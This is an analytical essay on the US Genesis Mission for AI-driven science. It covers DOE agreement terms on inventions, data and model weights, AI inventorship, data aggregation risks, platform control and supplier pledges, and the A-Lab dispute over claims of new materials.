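The most detailed public answer is the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of templates for the first Genesis teams. An "other transaction" is a flexible kind of federal agreement that is neither an ordinary grant nor a purchase. Each team negotiates its own version, so signed agreements may differ from these terms:

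| Result | Who owns it | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The team may keep it | A free, permanent licence to use it, including in the American Science Cloud |
| Data under open terms | The team may claim copyright | The right to use and publish everything the team delivers |
| Data under proprietary terms | The team may claim copyright | Use within government at first, and full rights when protection ends |
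| Fine-tuned model | The developer, both partners jointly, or a split between them | A licence that respects the protection period |

The sample data agreement sets the protection period at five years. It also distinguishes data a team produces during the project from data a company developed earlier at its own expense. The government may use a company's earlier trade secrets internally but needs permission to release them, with narrow exceptions for its contractors and for evaluation.

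MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that teams typically keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them. The templates contain the same arrangement, with conditions. Under the standard patent terms, a team has two months to tell DOE about an invention after the inventor reports it in writing, two years to decide whether to keep it, and another year to apply for a patent. If the team misses a deadline, DOE can claim the invention. If an owner isn't developing an invention, the government can also make the owner license it to others.

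The manufacturing rule could be the most expensive condition. Products that use an invention from an award must be made substantially in the United States unless the team obtains a waiver. Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that this rule applies to every award. A team that breaks it could lose all its inventions from the project without compensation, so a battery company whose suppliers are mostly in Asia might not be able to keep its inventions.

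The templates also make the order's vague vetting requirement more specific. A foreign organisation needs a waiver to join a team. Project leaders must disclose their other funding and foreign connections, and DOE must approve any leaders who join later. A team can't appeal DOE's decision in a security review.

Under the proprietary terms, a team also needs DOE's permission to share unpublished data with any foreign-owned organisation for two years after the project. The restriction doesn't cover free release to the general public, so a team could make its data public if export rules and its partners allowed it, but would need permission to share the same data privately with a Canadian company.

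### The company that took the weights

The sample data agreement offers three ways to assign ownership of a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that a team has trained further on its own data. The partner that developed the model can own the weights, both partners can own them, or the laboratory can own the design and training code while the company owns the weights for its particular task.

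Even if the battery company owns the weights, it has to respect the licence on the data it used. The laboratory licenses its existing data only for work on the project, so on a strict reading the company couldn't sell the model without further permission. But one deployment option gives the company a permanent licence to deploy the finished model in the United States. These terms seem to conflict, and the partners would need to resolve this before training starts.

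In either case, the templates require the team to deliver its model and make it available to scientists through the American Science Cloud. The company would take one copy of the weights and leave another. The platform could let scientists run the model without downloading it, which would protect the company's secrets during the five years.

This is a reasonable exchange if other companies can train on the same measurements under similar terms, but a poor one if a single company has exclusive use of them. Outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened, because the partners divide their rights in a separate project agreement. Even DOE may not see the whole agreement, because a team can black out business-sensitive parts that DOE doesn't need for checking compliance.

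DOE is also pursuing a more open approach. One of its templates commits both partners to releasing their data, code and weights under an open-source licence. In August the Department of Energy (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, a planned model for science whose weights anyone will be able to download, and invited organisations to contribute training data. The first deadline was only a week after the announcement, which would suit groups whose data was already prepared. DOE expects to set new deadlines every three months.

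### When software has the idea

A team can patent an invention only if it has a recognized inventor, and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) accepts only humans as inventors. The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) confirms this rule and applies the same standard whether or not the inventor used AI. The guidance treats AI systems as comparable to laboratory equipment, according to Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025).

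The legal test for inventorship is conception. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* explains that a person must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, so that only ordinary skill is needed to make it. Owning the robot or paying for the experiment doesn't make someone an inventor.

The chemists in the Chan-Lam project might have difficulty patenting the use of TEMPO to raise the yield. They approved the experiment and confirmed the result by hand, but GPT-5.4 suggested the central idea. Under guidance from 2024, giving an AI a problem or goal didn't count as conception, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). The patent office has withdrawn that guidance, but the ordinary test could easily lead to the same conclusion.

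Some lawyers now see more room for people who use AI to claim inventorship. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions* suggests that choosing a valuable AI result, interpreting it or writing an insightful prompt may be enough, depending on the case. A chemist who picked TEMPO from a long list and understood why it might work would have a better claim than one who only pressed "approve".

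The rule gives companies a reason to describe the same project in two ways. Molecule.one's claim that AI "conceived" its new reaction may impress investors, but a patent applicant must attribute conception to a person. A detailed record of what the AI and the chemists each suggested would help resolve this conflict and discourage a company from exaggerating the AI's role to customers and the chemists' role to the patent office.

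If nobody qualifies as the inventor, the team probably can't get a valid patent, and a promise that it may keep its inventions is worth little. The team could publish the discovery for everyone to use or try to keep it secret. A company that has spent millions on robots would often prefer secrecy, so a rule that denies patents for AI-generated ideas could reduce sharing.

### When harmless datasets are joined

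Removing names from a dataset may not protect the people in it. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched hospital records without names to a public list of voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both contained postcodes, birth dates and sex, so she could identify the medical records of the state's governor.

This works because postcode, birth date and sex are often enough to identify one person. In a postcode with 25,000 residents whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex (365 × 80 × 2), more than twice the number of residents. About 65% of the residents would therefore have a combination that nobody else shares. Neither dataset reveals much alone, but together they attach names to diagnoses, a problem known as aggregation.

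Security-sensitive facts can emerge in the same way. Someone who combined a laboratory's instrument bookings, chemical orders and staff travel records, each unremarkable on its own, might work out what a defence project was making and how far it had got. A platform makes this easier because it puts many datasets behind one login, in compatible formats, and an agent can compare them much faster than a person. Good metadata helps the agent match records, so making data AI-ready can increase the risk.

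The sample data agreement requires partners to remove identifying details from personal data and assess whether someone could restore them. That assessment can go out of date, because a safe dataset may become risky when another team adds one that can be matched with it. The platform would therefore need to check combinations of datasets. With 1,000 datasets, there are almost 500,000 pairs to check, as well as larger groups.

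The templates let DOE review a team's results at any time to decide whether to classify them. A team must also report anything it thinks may need classification. This is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing that an unclassified analysis has revealed a secret. LawAI argues that the government should update its oversight of dual-use research as AI, large datasets and automated laboratories are combined. That is a good reason to review combined data as well as each source. Hazardous biological data needs further screening.

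### Open data, restricted data and a partial compromise

AlphaFold is probably the best argument for open data. It learned from protein structures that scientists had deposited in a public archive over about 50 years, most of them without foreseeing this use. Open data also lets outsiders find mistakes and gives a small university the same starting material as a large company.

But anyone can use freely available data, including rival governments and companies that will never share anything in return. A government therefore has to judge whether its rivals would gain more from the data than its own researchers would, and for most measurements of salts or galaxies they surely would not. A laboratory that spends years collecting measurements may also see a richer group publish the best result first. A short delay before release can reduce this problem.

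Companies have a strong case for restricting access to data they already own. A drug company won't contribute its failed compounds to a platform if competitors can read the list, and those failures may be exactly the data needed to train a model. Patients also need to trust that a hospital won't release their records. But other scientists can't check restricted data, and AI changes so quickly that the data may have little scientific use left when a five-year protection period ends.

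The usual compromise is to run computations where the data is stored. The owner keeps the only copy, records every request and can refuse later ones. This also avoids moving huge files. Federated learning extends the approach to training models across several institutions.

Even when data stays in place, answers to questions about it can reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a hospital releases only averages. A researcher asks for the average drug dose of 20 patients and gets 50 milligrams, then asks about the same group without one patient and gets 49. The doses total 1,000 milligrams for the 20 patients and 931 for the remaining 19, so the omitted patient took 69. The hospital can limit such questions or add small random errors to its answers, but both measures make the data less useful to honest researchers.

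Trained weights can also leak data, because models sometimes memorise unusual examples. The sample data agreement therefore requires partners to test for memorisation with synthetic data. These tests can find leaks, but they can't rule out leaks from untested questions.

Researchers who can't see the data can also miss problems in it. A person reading the electrolyte table might notice the blank temperature in A3, but a program that returns only the average conductivity would hide it. Someone with full access therefore has to prepare the data and answer questions about it. Storing the data in one place doesn't determine who owns the resulting model, so the battery company and the laboratory would still need their agreement.

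### Cuts to data collection

All of this depends on researchers continuing to make measurements. Critics complain that the US government is promoting AI that uses scientific data while cutting the research that produces it. Deborah Ross made a version of this argument when she objected to cancelled grants. The largest example by value is the proposed cut to the National Science Foundation, which is so far only a request to Congress.

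In May 2025, two months before the White House called scientific datasets a strategic asset, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration announced that it would stop updating its database of weather disasters that cost at least a billion dollars. The records from 1980 to 2024 remained available, so researchers could still train models on them. Climate Central, a nonprofit, revived the database that October. This limited the damage but moved the cost of a public record to donors.

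The complaint is weaker for DOE's own facilities, because the extra operating hours in the House bill should produce more data. The NSF's Genesis money for preparing datasets does less to address it, because it improves existing data but can't replace a field study that ended when its grant did. If funding returns, scientists can repeat most laboratory measurements, but not missed field observations such as last year's river levels.

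## Whether connected platforms concentrate control

A data owner, a model supplier and a government department can each refuse a researcher something she needs. When one platform connects all of them, a single refusal can affect many more people. PYMNTS, a business news site, wrote that the Genesis Mission in effect makes today's cloud and chip companies the "gatekeepers of federally-backed scientific compute". The full argument behind this worry has four premises:

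1. Research in many fields comes to need the platform.
2. A few parties control who can enter it, which models it offers or which computers it runs on.
3. Users can't leave cheaply.
4. Those parties' interests differ from the public's.

If all four are true, a few parties can steer science. A researcher who doesn't need the platform can ignore a refusal, and one who can easily leave can take her work elsewhere. If the people in control wanted exactly what the public wants, their power would matter less, though they could still make mistakes. They could have this power even if nobody has yet abused a platform.

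### How much research needs a platform

Michael Kratsios of the White House told a House committee in July 2026 that Genesis would be "the central hub for the entire federal government" in AI for science, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. The other agencies taking part will use DOE's platform. Kratsios also released a report urging the government to shift research money from universities towards individual scientists and AI-ready systems, according to The Next Web. If agencies follow that advice, a scientist may need to use the platform to win a grant even when her experiment doesn't require it.

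Scientists also have career reasons to use AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. The advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, though this comparison can't fully establish that AI caused it.

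But a scientist who needs AI may not need a shared platform. The study detected AI use in only 0.75% of the papers, and two of the most common methods, support vector machines and principal component analysis, usually run on a laptop. The benefits also vary by field. *AI in Science*, an economics working paper, contrasts biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where the anomalies that might lead to a new theory are rare.

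Demand for the first Genesis awards doesn't settle the matter either, because most scientists would apply for a grant whether or not they wanted the platform. The premise is plausible for fields such as fusion, which already depend on supercomputers, but fairly weak for science as a whole.

### Who controls entry, models and computing

DOE runs the login and the model gateway, so it has the most direct control over access. In February 2026 it also created the Genesis Mission Consortium as a "single, coordinated access point" for members and resources, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*. The consortium's working groups cover model validation, data governance and data sharing, so its members may influence rules that everyone else must follow.

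In July the Department of Energy (2026) listed the consortium's members as its 17 national laboratories, five nuclear-security plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations. The department was only then extending membership to academic institutions. The number of outside members had grown to about 70 by November.

Companies also have some influence over who can compete for money. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that a large team needed a private-sector partner to apply to the $293 million competition. A university group without one could apply only as a small team, for a much smaller award. Still, more than 150 companies joined the first projects, so no single company could keep a group out.

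The strongest objection to this premise is that the platform has many competing suppliers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists several chip makers, several cloud companies and four leading developers of language models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DOE also has its own supercomputers. But the agreements are memorandums of understanding, which usually record an intention to cooperate without binding either side, and some of the organisations had only expressed interest. The agreements are therefore weak evidence of who will supply what.

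The pledges made since then are less evenly spread than a list of members suggests. Eleven companies promised $2.4 billion in computing credits and tools at a White House summit on 8 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* gives the amounts:

| Company | Pledge | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 42% |
| AMD | $500 million | 21% |
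| OpenAI | $200 million | 8% |
| Anthropic and Google | $150 million each | 6% each |
| AMP and Emerald AI | $100 million each | 4% each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron | $50 million each | 2% each |

Two chip designers account for almost two-thirds of the total, so a researcher could choose among three language models and find that all three run on chips from the same company. Most agents in use also rely on a small set of proprietary models, according to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues.

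Two weeks after the mission began, Kara (2025) predicted in *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* that its early gains would widen the gap between large and small institutions, because a few big companies and the national laboratories already held most of the capacity. The consortium's membership in July was consistent with that forecast.

### What the company pledges are worth

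Whether the companies appear to be paying for most of the mission depends on which federal figure their pledges are compared with. By November the pledges came to $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop. That is 8.5 times the $293 million that DOE originally set aside for research teams, but only about half of the $5 billion that federal agencies have committed.

The ratio of 8.5 is weak evidence, partly because DOE's awards are money while the October pledges are credits and tools, and the White House fact sheet doesn't explain how the companies valued them. In a hypothetical example, a company lists an hour on a chip at $10, charges large customers $6, and spends $2 to run the chip when it would otherwise be idle. It could describe a gift of one million hours as worth $10 million, although a large customer would pay $6 million for them and the company might spend only $2 million.

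If the chips are busy, though, the company has to turn away a paying customer, and the gift does cost it about $6 million. Credits are also of little use to researchers who can't get a machine when they need one. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* reports that cloud companies already face high demand, and that it is unclear how they will set computing aside for scientists.

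The fact sheet also doesn't state the period the total covers. Amazon's $50 million runs over three years, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. IBM has separately offered up to $50 million of access to quantum computers over five years, according to GovConWire. If all the pledges lasted five years, they would average $500 million a year, as valued by the companies themselves.

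Some of the announcements probably overlap. DOE reported more than $800 million in partner commitments in July, and adding this to October's $2.4 billion would give $3.2 billion, well above the November total. The pledges are also meant to support more than 15 agencies, while the $293 million was only for DOE's teams.

A better measure of dependence would be the share of the platform's computing hours and model requests that companies supply for free, and the number of projects that would stop if the credits ran out. A team that builds its whole analysis around a small gift can become very dependent on it.

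### Whether users can leave

A dispute in early 2026 showed how quickly the US government could drop a model supplier. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, PBS reported. After the talks failed, President Trump ordered most agencies to stop using the company's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to stop. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's terms of service had become unacceptable on national security grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026).

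At the time, Claude was available at Berkeley Lab and across Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). Within days, the State Department, the Treasury and the health department announced that they had stopped using it, joining the Pentagon in moving to rivals such as OpenAI (Daily Sabah, *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*, 2026). This is good evidence against the claim that users can't leave.

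But agencies had used Claude largely for general tasks such as chatbots, coding and drafting, and only some of them replaced it, according to FedScoop. Replacing the model behind a working experiment is harder, because a team that has adjusted its agent's instructions, tools and error checks to one model has to test everything again with the next, perhaps while samples are spoiling. The rules were also unclear for a time. Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, found that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether using Claude would put their government work at risk.

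The exclusion from Genesis was temporary, since Anthropic was among the companies that made pledges in October. Laboratories had no say when the supplier tried to limit what its customer could do with the model, or when the customer then removed the supplier.

A model gateway reduces one of these powers and increases the other. If a supplier raises its prices, a project can send its requests to another model by changing a setting, though it still has to repeat its tests. Suppliers know this, which should make them more careful about their terms.

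The gateway's operator gains much of the power that suppliers lose. If each laboratory had its own contract, an official who wanted to remove a model would have to contact every laboratory, and some might object. With a gateway, the operator can remove the model for every project at once, or cancel one researcher's key. The danger depends on whether the operator must give notice and reasons, and whether users can connect their own model instead.

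### When the model changes during a study

A supplier can disrupt research without denying anyone access. Suppose an ecologist uses a closed model for a year to find diseased leaves in photographs. In June the supplier updates the model but keeps its name, and the new version marks 12% of leaves as diseased where the old one would have marked 10%. The ecologist's graph now shows disease rising by a fifth in early summer, and she might reasonably attribute the increase to the weather when the update caused it.

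She could catch the error by giving the model the same 200 photographs every month. If its answers change, the model must have changed, because the photographs haven't. A model that gives slightly different answers each time would need several runs. She could then reanalyse the whole year with the new version. Reanalysis can't fix the problem when a model has been choosing experiments, because the robot has already run the ones the old version picked.

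Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, who want laboratories to manage models like instruments, see a growing case for open-weight models, particularly when the developers document the training data. A laboratory can download an open-weight model, and the supplier can't withdraw that copy later. Open weights also help researchers in places where the best-known closed models may not be available. The group mentions Europe, which has few alternatives of its own.

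Open weights also have drawbacks. The laboratory needs hardware and staff to run the model, which may be less capable than the best closed ones. The laboratory can't tell from the weights alone what the developers trained the model on. Adopting an open model makes a laboratory less dependent on OpenAI or Google but not on Nvidia, because the model still needs chips.

For many projects, a mix of closed and open models would be sensible. The ecologist could ask a closed model for ideas about what to study, since a change in the model would do little harm there, and use a fixed copy of an open model to produce measurements that she has to compare over time. DOE's planned Genesis-Science-1 could be the open model if it is good enough.

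### Whose interests the suppliers serve

Companies join the Genesis Mission partly because they expect to earn money from it. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, who said companies invest first "and then the revenue will flow". He also said the arrangement was less about money than building something together. Free credits are a common and legitimate way to win customers, but the supplier benefits if researchers find its service easy to start using and hard to leave.

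A company can also be both a donor and a recipient. DOE selected IBM to lead one of its projects, and IBM is also offering the mission quantum computing. This doesn't show that the offer helped IBM win. DOE could reduce doubt about this by publishing how it separates the officials who negotiate pledges from the reviewers who score projects.

The harshest criticism concerns the President. Mother Jones reported that at the October summit Trump gave national medals to leaders of technology companies, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AMD's Lisa Su and Google's Sergey Brin. It cited CNBC reporting that all the recipients had contributed to Trump or to Republican causes. Trump's financial disclosures from September showed that he had bought or sold shares in Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent company, among others. The magazine concluded that he was replacing research institutions with companies that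 had "curried favor with him".

The medals, donations and share trades are a serious reason for scrutiny, but they don't show that anyone changed a scientific decision. The article also names xAI and Palantir among the companies behind the $2.4 billion, though neither is on the fact sheet's list of 11. The relationship isn't always friendly. The Straits Times reported that the administration suspended Microsoft from a visa programme hours before Trump gave its chief executive a medal.

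Officials have defended the partnerships in general terms. Darío Gil told FedScoop that private companies, universities and philanthropies were part of the design from the beginning. That answer doesn't address the donations or the President's shares.

A more basic objection to the idea that suppliers will steer science is that Nvidia has little reason to care whether a researcher studies batteries or galaxies, since it earns the same from an hour of computing on either. It does have a reason to favour research that uses a lot of computing over a cheap experiment that would answer the same question. The officials who write the list of national challenges are mainly the ones who choose the subjects. Government is therefore more of a concern than companies for control over topics, though companies are the greater concern for control over tools and terms.

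### The case that a shared platform spreads control

Supporters of Genesis can reply that scientific equipment was already concentrated. A chemist at a small college had no supercomputer, robotic laboratory, or lawyers to negotiate with five model suppliers. She could apply to a user facility, but for most other equipment she had to find a partner at a large laboratory, who could turn her down for any reason. If a shared platform gives her the same login, models and data as a scientist at Berkeley, she depends on fewer people than before. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, said in July that the platform "levels the playing field" for participating institutions, FedScoop reported.

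This is the promise in Gil's phrase "an internet of science". In February he said that the mission needs an approach where "everybody's invited, everybody can participate", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). FedScoop reported that Brian Stone, the National Science Foundation's chief of staff, made a similar comparison in July when he recalled the agency's early work connecting universities to the internet. A centrally administered network can still be very useful to people far from the centre.

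So far the evidence for this promise is thin. Universities lead most of the first projects. The Department of Energy says responses to its competition came from all 50 states, but one large university in each state could produce that result. Most small colleges can't test the promise yet because the platform is open only to selected teams.

DOE could show whether it is keeping the promise by publishing a few figures every year:

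- active users and computing hours, grouped by the size of each institution's research budget
- the share of hours that goes to institutions without a supercomputer of their own
- approval rates and waiting times for each group
- the number of users who had never worked with a DOE facility before

Counting accounts alone would be misleading. If small colleges held 40% of the accounts but used 1% of the hours, they would have access to the platform but get little time on it. DOE also needs figures from before the platform opened, because some small colleges already used DOE facilities. A rise in their share of hours from, say, 2% to 6% over three years would be good evidence for Gil's side.

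### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

A platform could also steer research without anyone deciding to do so, if scientists move towards the problems where AI works best. The Nature study is the largest attempt to measure this. Hao and colleagues used software to turn the title and abstract of each paper into 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar numbers and lie close together on a kind of map. They then took samples of papers and measured how far each sample spread:

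`Knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖`

Here `pᵢ` is the position of a paper and `c` is the average position of the sample, so the formula gives the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 narrower fields.

Hao and colleagues also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. These papers cited each other 22% less when the earlier work used AI. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around one popular paper but take little notice of one another, so some may duplicate each other's work.

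A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relation to how much AI its researchers used, but the amount of available data did seem to matter. This matters for Genesis because officials choose the challenges and the mission prepares data for them. Well-prepared data could attract scientists who never applied for a grant, while subjects with few measurements could fall further behind.

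According to the study's summary, AI "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63%, but this figure compares AI papers with other papers. It doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount, which would be surprising when AI papers make up less than 1% of the total. Abstracts that mention neural networks may also be closer together on the map partly because they share those words. The range is calculated from the farthest paper, so it can depend heavily on one unusual paper, although a second measure, of how evenly papers cover the map, gave a result in the same direction.

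Most of the data predates large language models, and the study misses AI use that a title or abstract doesn't mention. One result also complicates the study's conclusion, because the papers that build on a single AI paper cover a range of topics about 3.5% wider than those that build on a non-AI paper.

AlphaFold provides evidence in the other direction. In July 2021, biologists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40% compared with research on proteins that already had one. Early drug development has not so far shifted towards these neglected proteins.

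The two studies are compatible because AlphaFold gave researchers information about neglected proteins, whereas most AI tools work best on subjects that already have plenty of data. A platform will probably narrow research if its robots spend their time adding measurements to the best-documented materials, but it could widen research if DOE reserves some robot time for subjects with little data. Hao and colleagues make a similar recommendation, calling for AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data.

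### Remedies

Each of the main proposals deals with a different part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Portability rules | The cost of leaving | Refusal of researchers who never got in |
| Several suppliers | A price rise, an outage or a withdrawn model | Shared dependence on the same chips, and the operator's control of entry |
| Reserved public capacity | Exclusion of people and topics outside the official priorities | Somebody still has to divide the machine time |
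| A governing board with users on it | Unexplained refusals and sudden changes to the rules | Domination by the largest users |

A portability rule would require the platform to let a project export its data, code, agent instructions and logs in formats other systems can read. DOE has promised that products made for Genesis will be "architecture-agnostic", which should mean that they don't depend on one kind of hardware. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want common interfaces for running models, scheduling chips and recording provenance, so that a workflow can move between platforms. DOE could test portability by moving one working project to another supplier each year and publishing how long it took, what it cost and whether the results agreed.

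Having several suppliers helps only if a project has tested more than one. A team that has used a single model for two years may find that its second choice fails when it is needed. Testing two models costs more, so it probably makes sense for a system that controls robots but not for a chatbot that summarises papers.

Public computing capacity outside the platform gives researchers an alternative. At the October summit, more than 14 universities in 10 states launched a consortium to build and share large computers, and five universities in North and South Carolina launched a smaller one, according to The Vanguard USA. The consortia could serve researchers whose work doesn't fit a national challenge. They would weaken DOE's control over who gets access, but probably not Nvidia's position, since they will also need chips.

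A governing board would give users a say in how the platform is run. To have real influence, it would need a vote on removing models, changing prices and suspending users, and some seats would have to go to small institutions. The government would presumably insist on being able to act immediately in a security emergency, but the board could review the decision afterwards. Such a board might not have prevented the ban in the Anthropic dispute, but it could have pressed for clear instructions and enough time for laboratories to finish their experiments.

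Portability should probably come first, because it is much easier to require before hundreds of teams have built their work around one system. It would also strengthen the other remedies. Users who can leave have more influence on a board, and spare computers at another university are more useful to a team that can move its work there. Only the reserved capacity would make much difference to researchers whom the platform never admitted.

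## Whether results can be checked as fast as they are produced

A researcher who uses a platform still has to find out whether its answers are true. A candidate is something that software or a first test picks out as promising, such as the electrolyte at the top of a list. It becomes a reproduced result when somebody repeats the work, preferably in another laboratory, and gets the same conductivity. It is a discovery only if it is also new to science and the explanation for it holds up. Two laboratories could agree on the conductivity without discovering anything if someone published the mixture 20 years ago or if both bought salt with the same impurity.

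Automation speeds up generating candidates the most, because software can do it without waiting for materials or machines. *From prediction to realization*, an article on AI in inorganic chemistry, reports that AI had identified millions of stable crystal structures, but laboratories had made only several hundred of them. AI can also produce papers faster than people can review them. Pal and Mueller (2026) report in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* that an AI system called FARS wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. A reviewer who spent one working day on each would need about eight months.

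Reproducing a result takes materials, machine time and usually a second team. Showing that the result is a discovery also takes someone who knows the field well enough to think of other explanations for it.

Mathematics and some kinds of programming are the main fields where results can be checked as fast as they are produced. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can accept or reject a candidate proof almost immediately. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

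### Why most promising candidates can be wrong

Suppose software proposes 10,000 electrolytes, and 1% of them are better than the best existing one. A quick robotic test passes 90% of the better electrolytes and 5% of the rest. It therefore passes 90 of the 100 better electrolytes and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 that pass, or about 15%, are improvements.

The problem is that good mixtures were so rare among the proposals, not that the test is especially bad. If 10% of the proposals were good, 67% of the flags would be right, so better proposals can help as much as a better test.

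Someone still has to work out which flags are right. If a careful check takes a skilled chemist three days, 585 checks would take one chemist 1,755 days, or about eight years at 220 working days a year. Software that proposed ten times as many mixtures of the same quality would create about 80 years of work.

A second test can remove most of this work if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The table assumes that the second test has the same error rates and that the robot runs it only on flagged mixtures. A "shared" false alarm is a bad mixture that fools both tests for the same reason:

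| Tests | Good mixtures flagged | Bad mixtures flagged | Flags that are right | Work to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 495 | 15% | 8.0 years |
| Two, independent | 81 | 25 | 77% | 1.4 years |
| Two, a tenth of false alarms shared | 81 | 72 | 53% | 2.1 years |
| Two, half shared | 81 | 260 | 24% | 4.6 years |
| Two, all shared | 81 | 495 | 14% | 7.9 years |

Two tests can produce the same false alarms if, for example, they use the same faulty thermometer or compare their results with the same incomplete database. Even a small overlap in false alarms makes the second test much less useful. A second test that repeats every false alarm leaves a slightly worse list than the first test alone, because it removes nine good mixtures and no bad ones.

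### The A-Lab dispute

Other researchers disputed claims that the A-Lab, an automated synthesis laboratory at Berkeley Lab, had made new materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Two more followed after people reground and reheated some samples.

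The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. Szymanski and colleagues kept only structures missing from a large catalogue of crystals people have made. They also removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in recipes extracted from about 24,000 papers. This procedure can show that a compound is absent from those sources, but not that nobody has made it.

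For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray machine for eight minutes. If the target made up half the powder or less, another program used the failed attempts to suggest a better recipe.

The identification depended entirely on those X-ray scans. The layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks. A neural network looked for the combination of compounds that best explained the peaks. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the group simulated them from the computed structures. A second program then performed Rietveld refinement, adjusting the details of a proposed structure until its calculated pattern fit the measured one as closely as possible.

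Just over three months later, chemists at Princeton and University College London concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, admired the robotics but found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that they counted as full successes:

| Problem | Compounds affected |
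|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The group fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound is real but already known | 3 |

The most common problem is the order of the atoms. Each element has its own fixed positions in the predicted crystals, but in many real crystals two similar elements share the same positions at random. Chemists already knew of disordered versions of many of the targets, but the Materials Project lists only ordered structures, so the ordered versions looked new.

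One target was an oxide of tin, antimony and lead. Its predicted ordered form and its known disordered form have almost identical X-ray patterns, partly because tin and antimony atoms have nearly the same number of electrons. Leeman and colleagues therefore preferred the simpler explanation, that the robot had made the known compound. For an oxide of magnesium and nickel, X-ray patterns can distinguish the two forms because the ordered one should produce extra peaks. Those peaks were missing.

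The critique by Leeman and colleagues also has weaknesses. They reconstructed the X-ray data from published graphs, so their data was less precise than the original, and they didn't call their alternative structures definitive.

More than a year after the critique, Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction*. They wrote that readers had misinterpreted the claims of novelty, which meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". This explanation is generous to the paper, which was first published as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The current title uses "inorganic" instead of "novel".

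The correction also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. The group reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. It confirmed 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive. (These aren't the same 36 that the critique examined. That set included the two compounds people had helped to make, and left out seven that made up less than half of their samples.)

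The claim to have discovered new materials therefore no longer stands. The remaining, narrower claim is that robots following recipes chosen by software made 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, in just over two weeks. Even this depends on a fairly lenient definition of success, because the corrected paper counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes and says many samples contain prominent by-products. Still, making a known compound from an unfamiliar recipe is useful, and few laboratories could attempt 353 recipes so quickly.

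The A-Lab did have a second test, since the refinement program checked the neural network's answer. But both programs used the same X-ray pattern, so neither can distinguish two structures that produce nearly the same pattern. This is the shared false alarm from the table. Leeman and colleagues recommend another kind of measurement in such cases, and the A-Lab group suggests adding electron microscopy.

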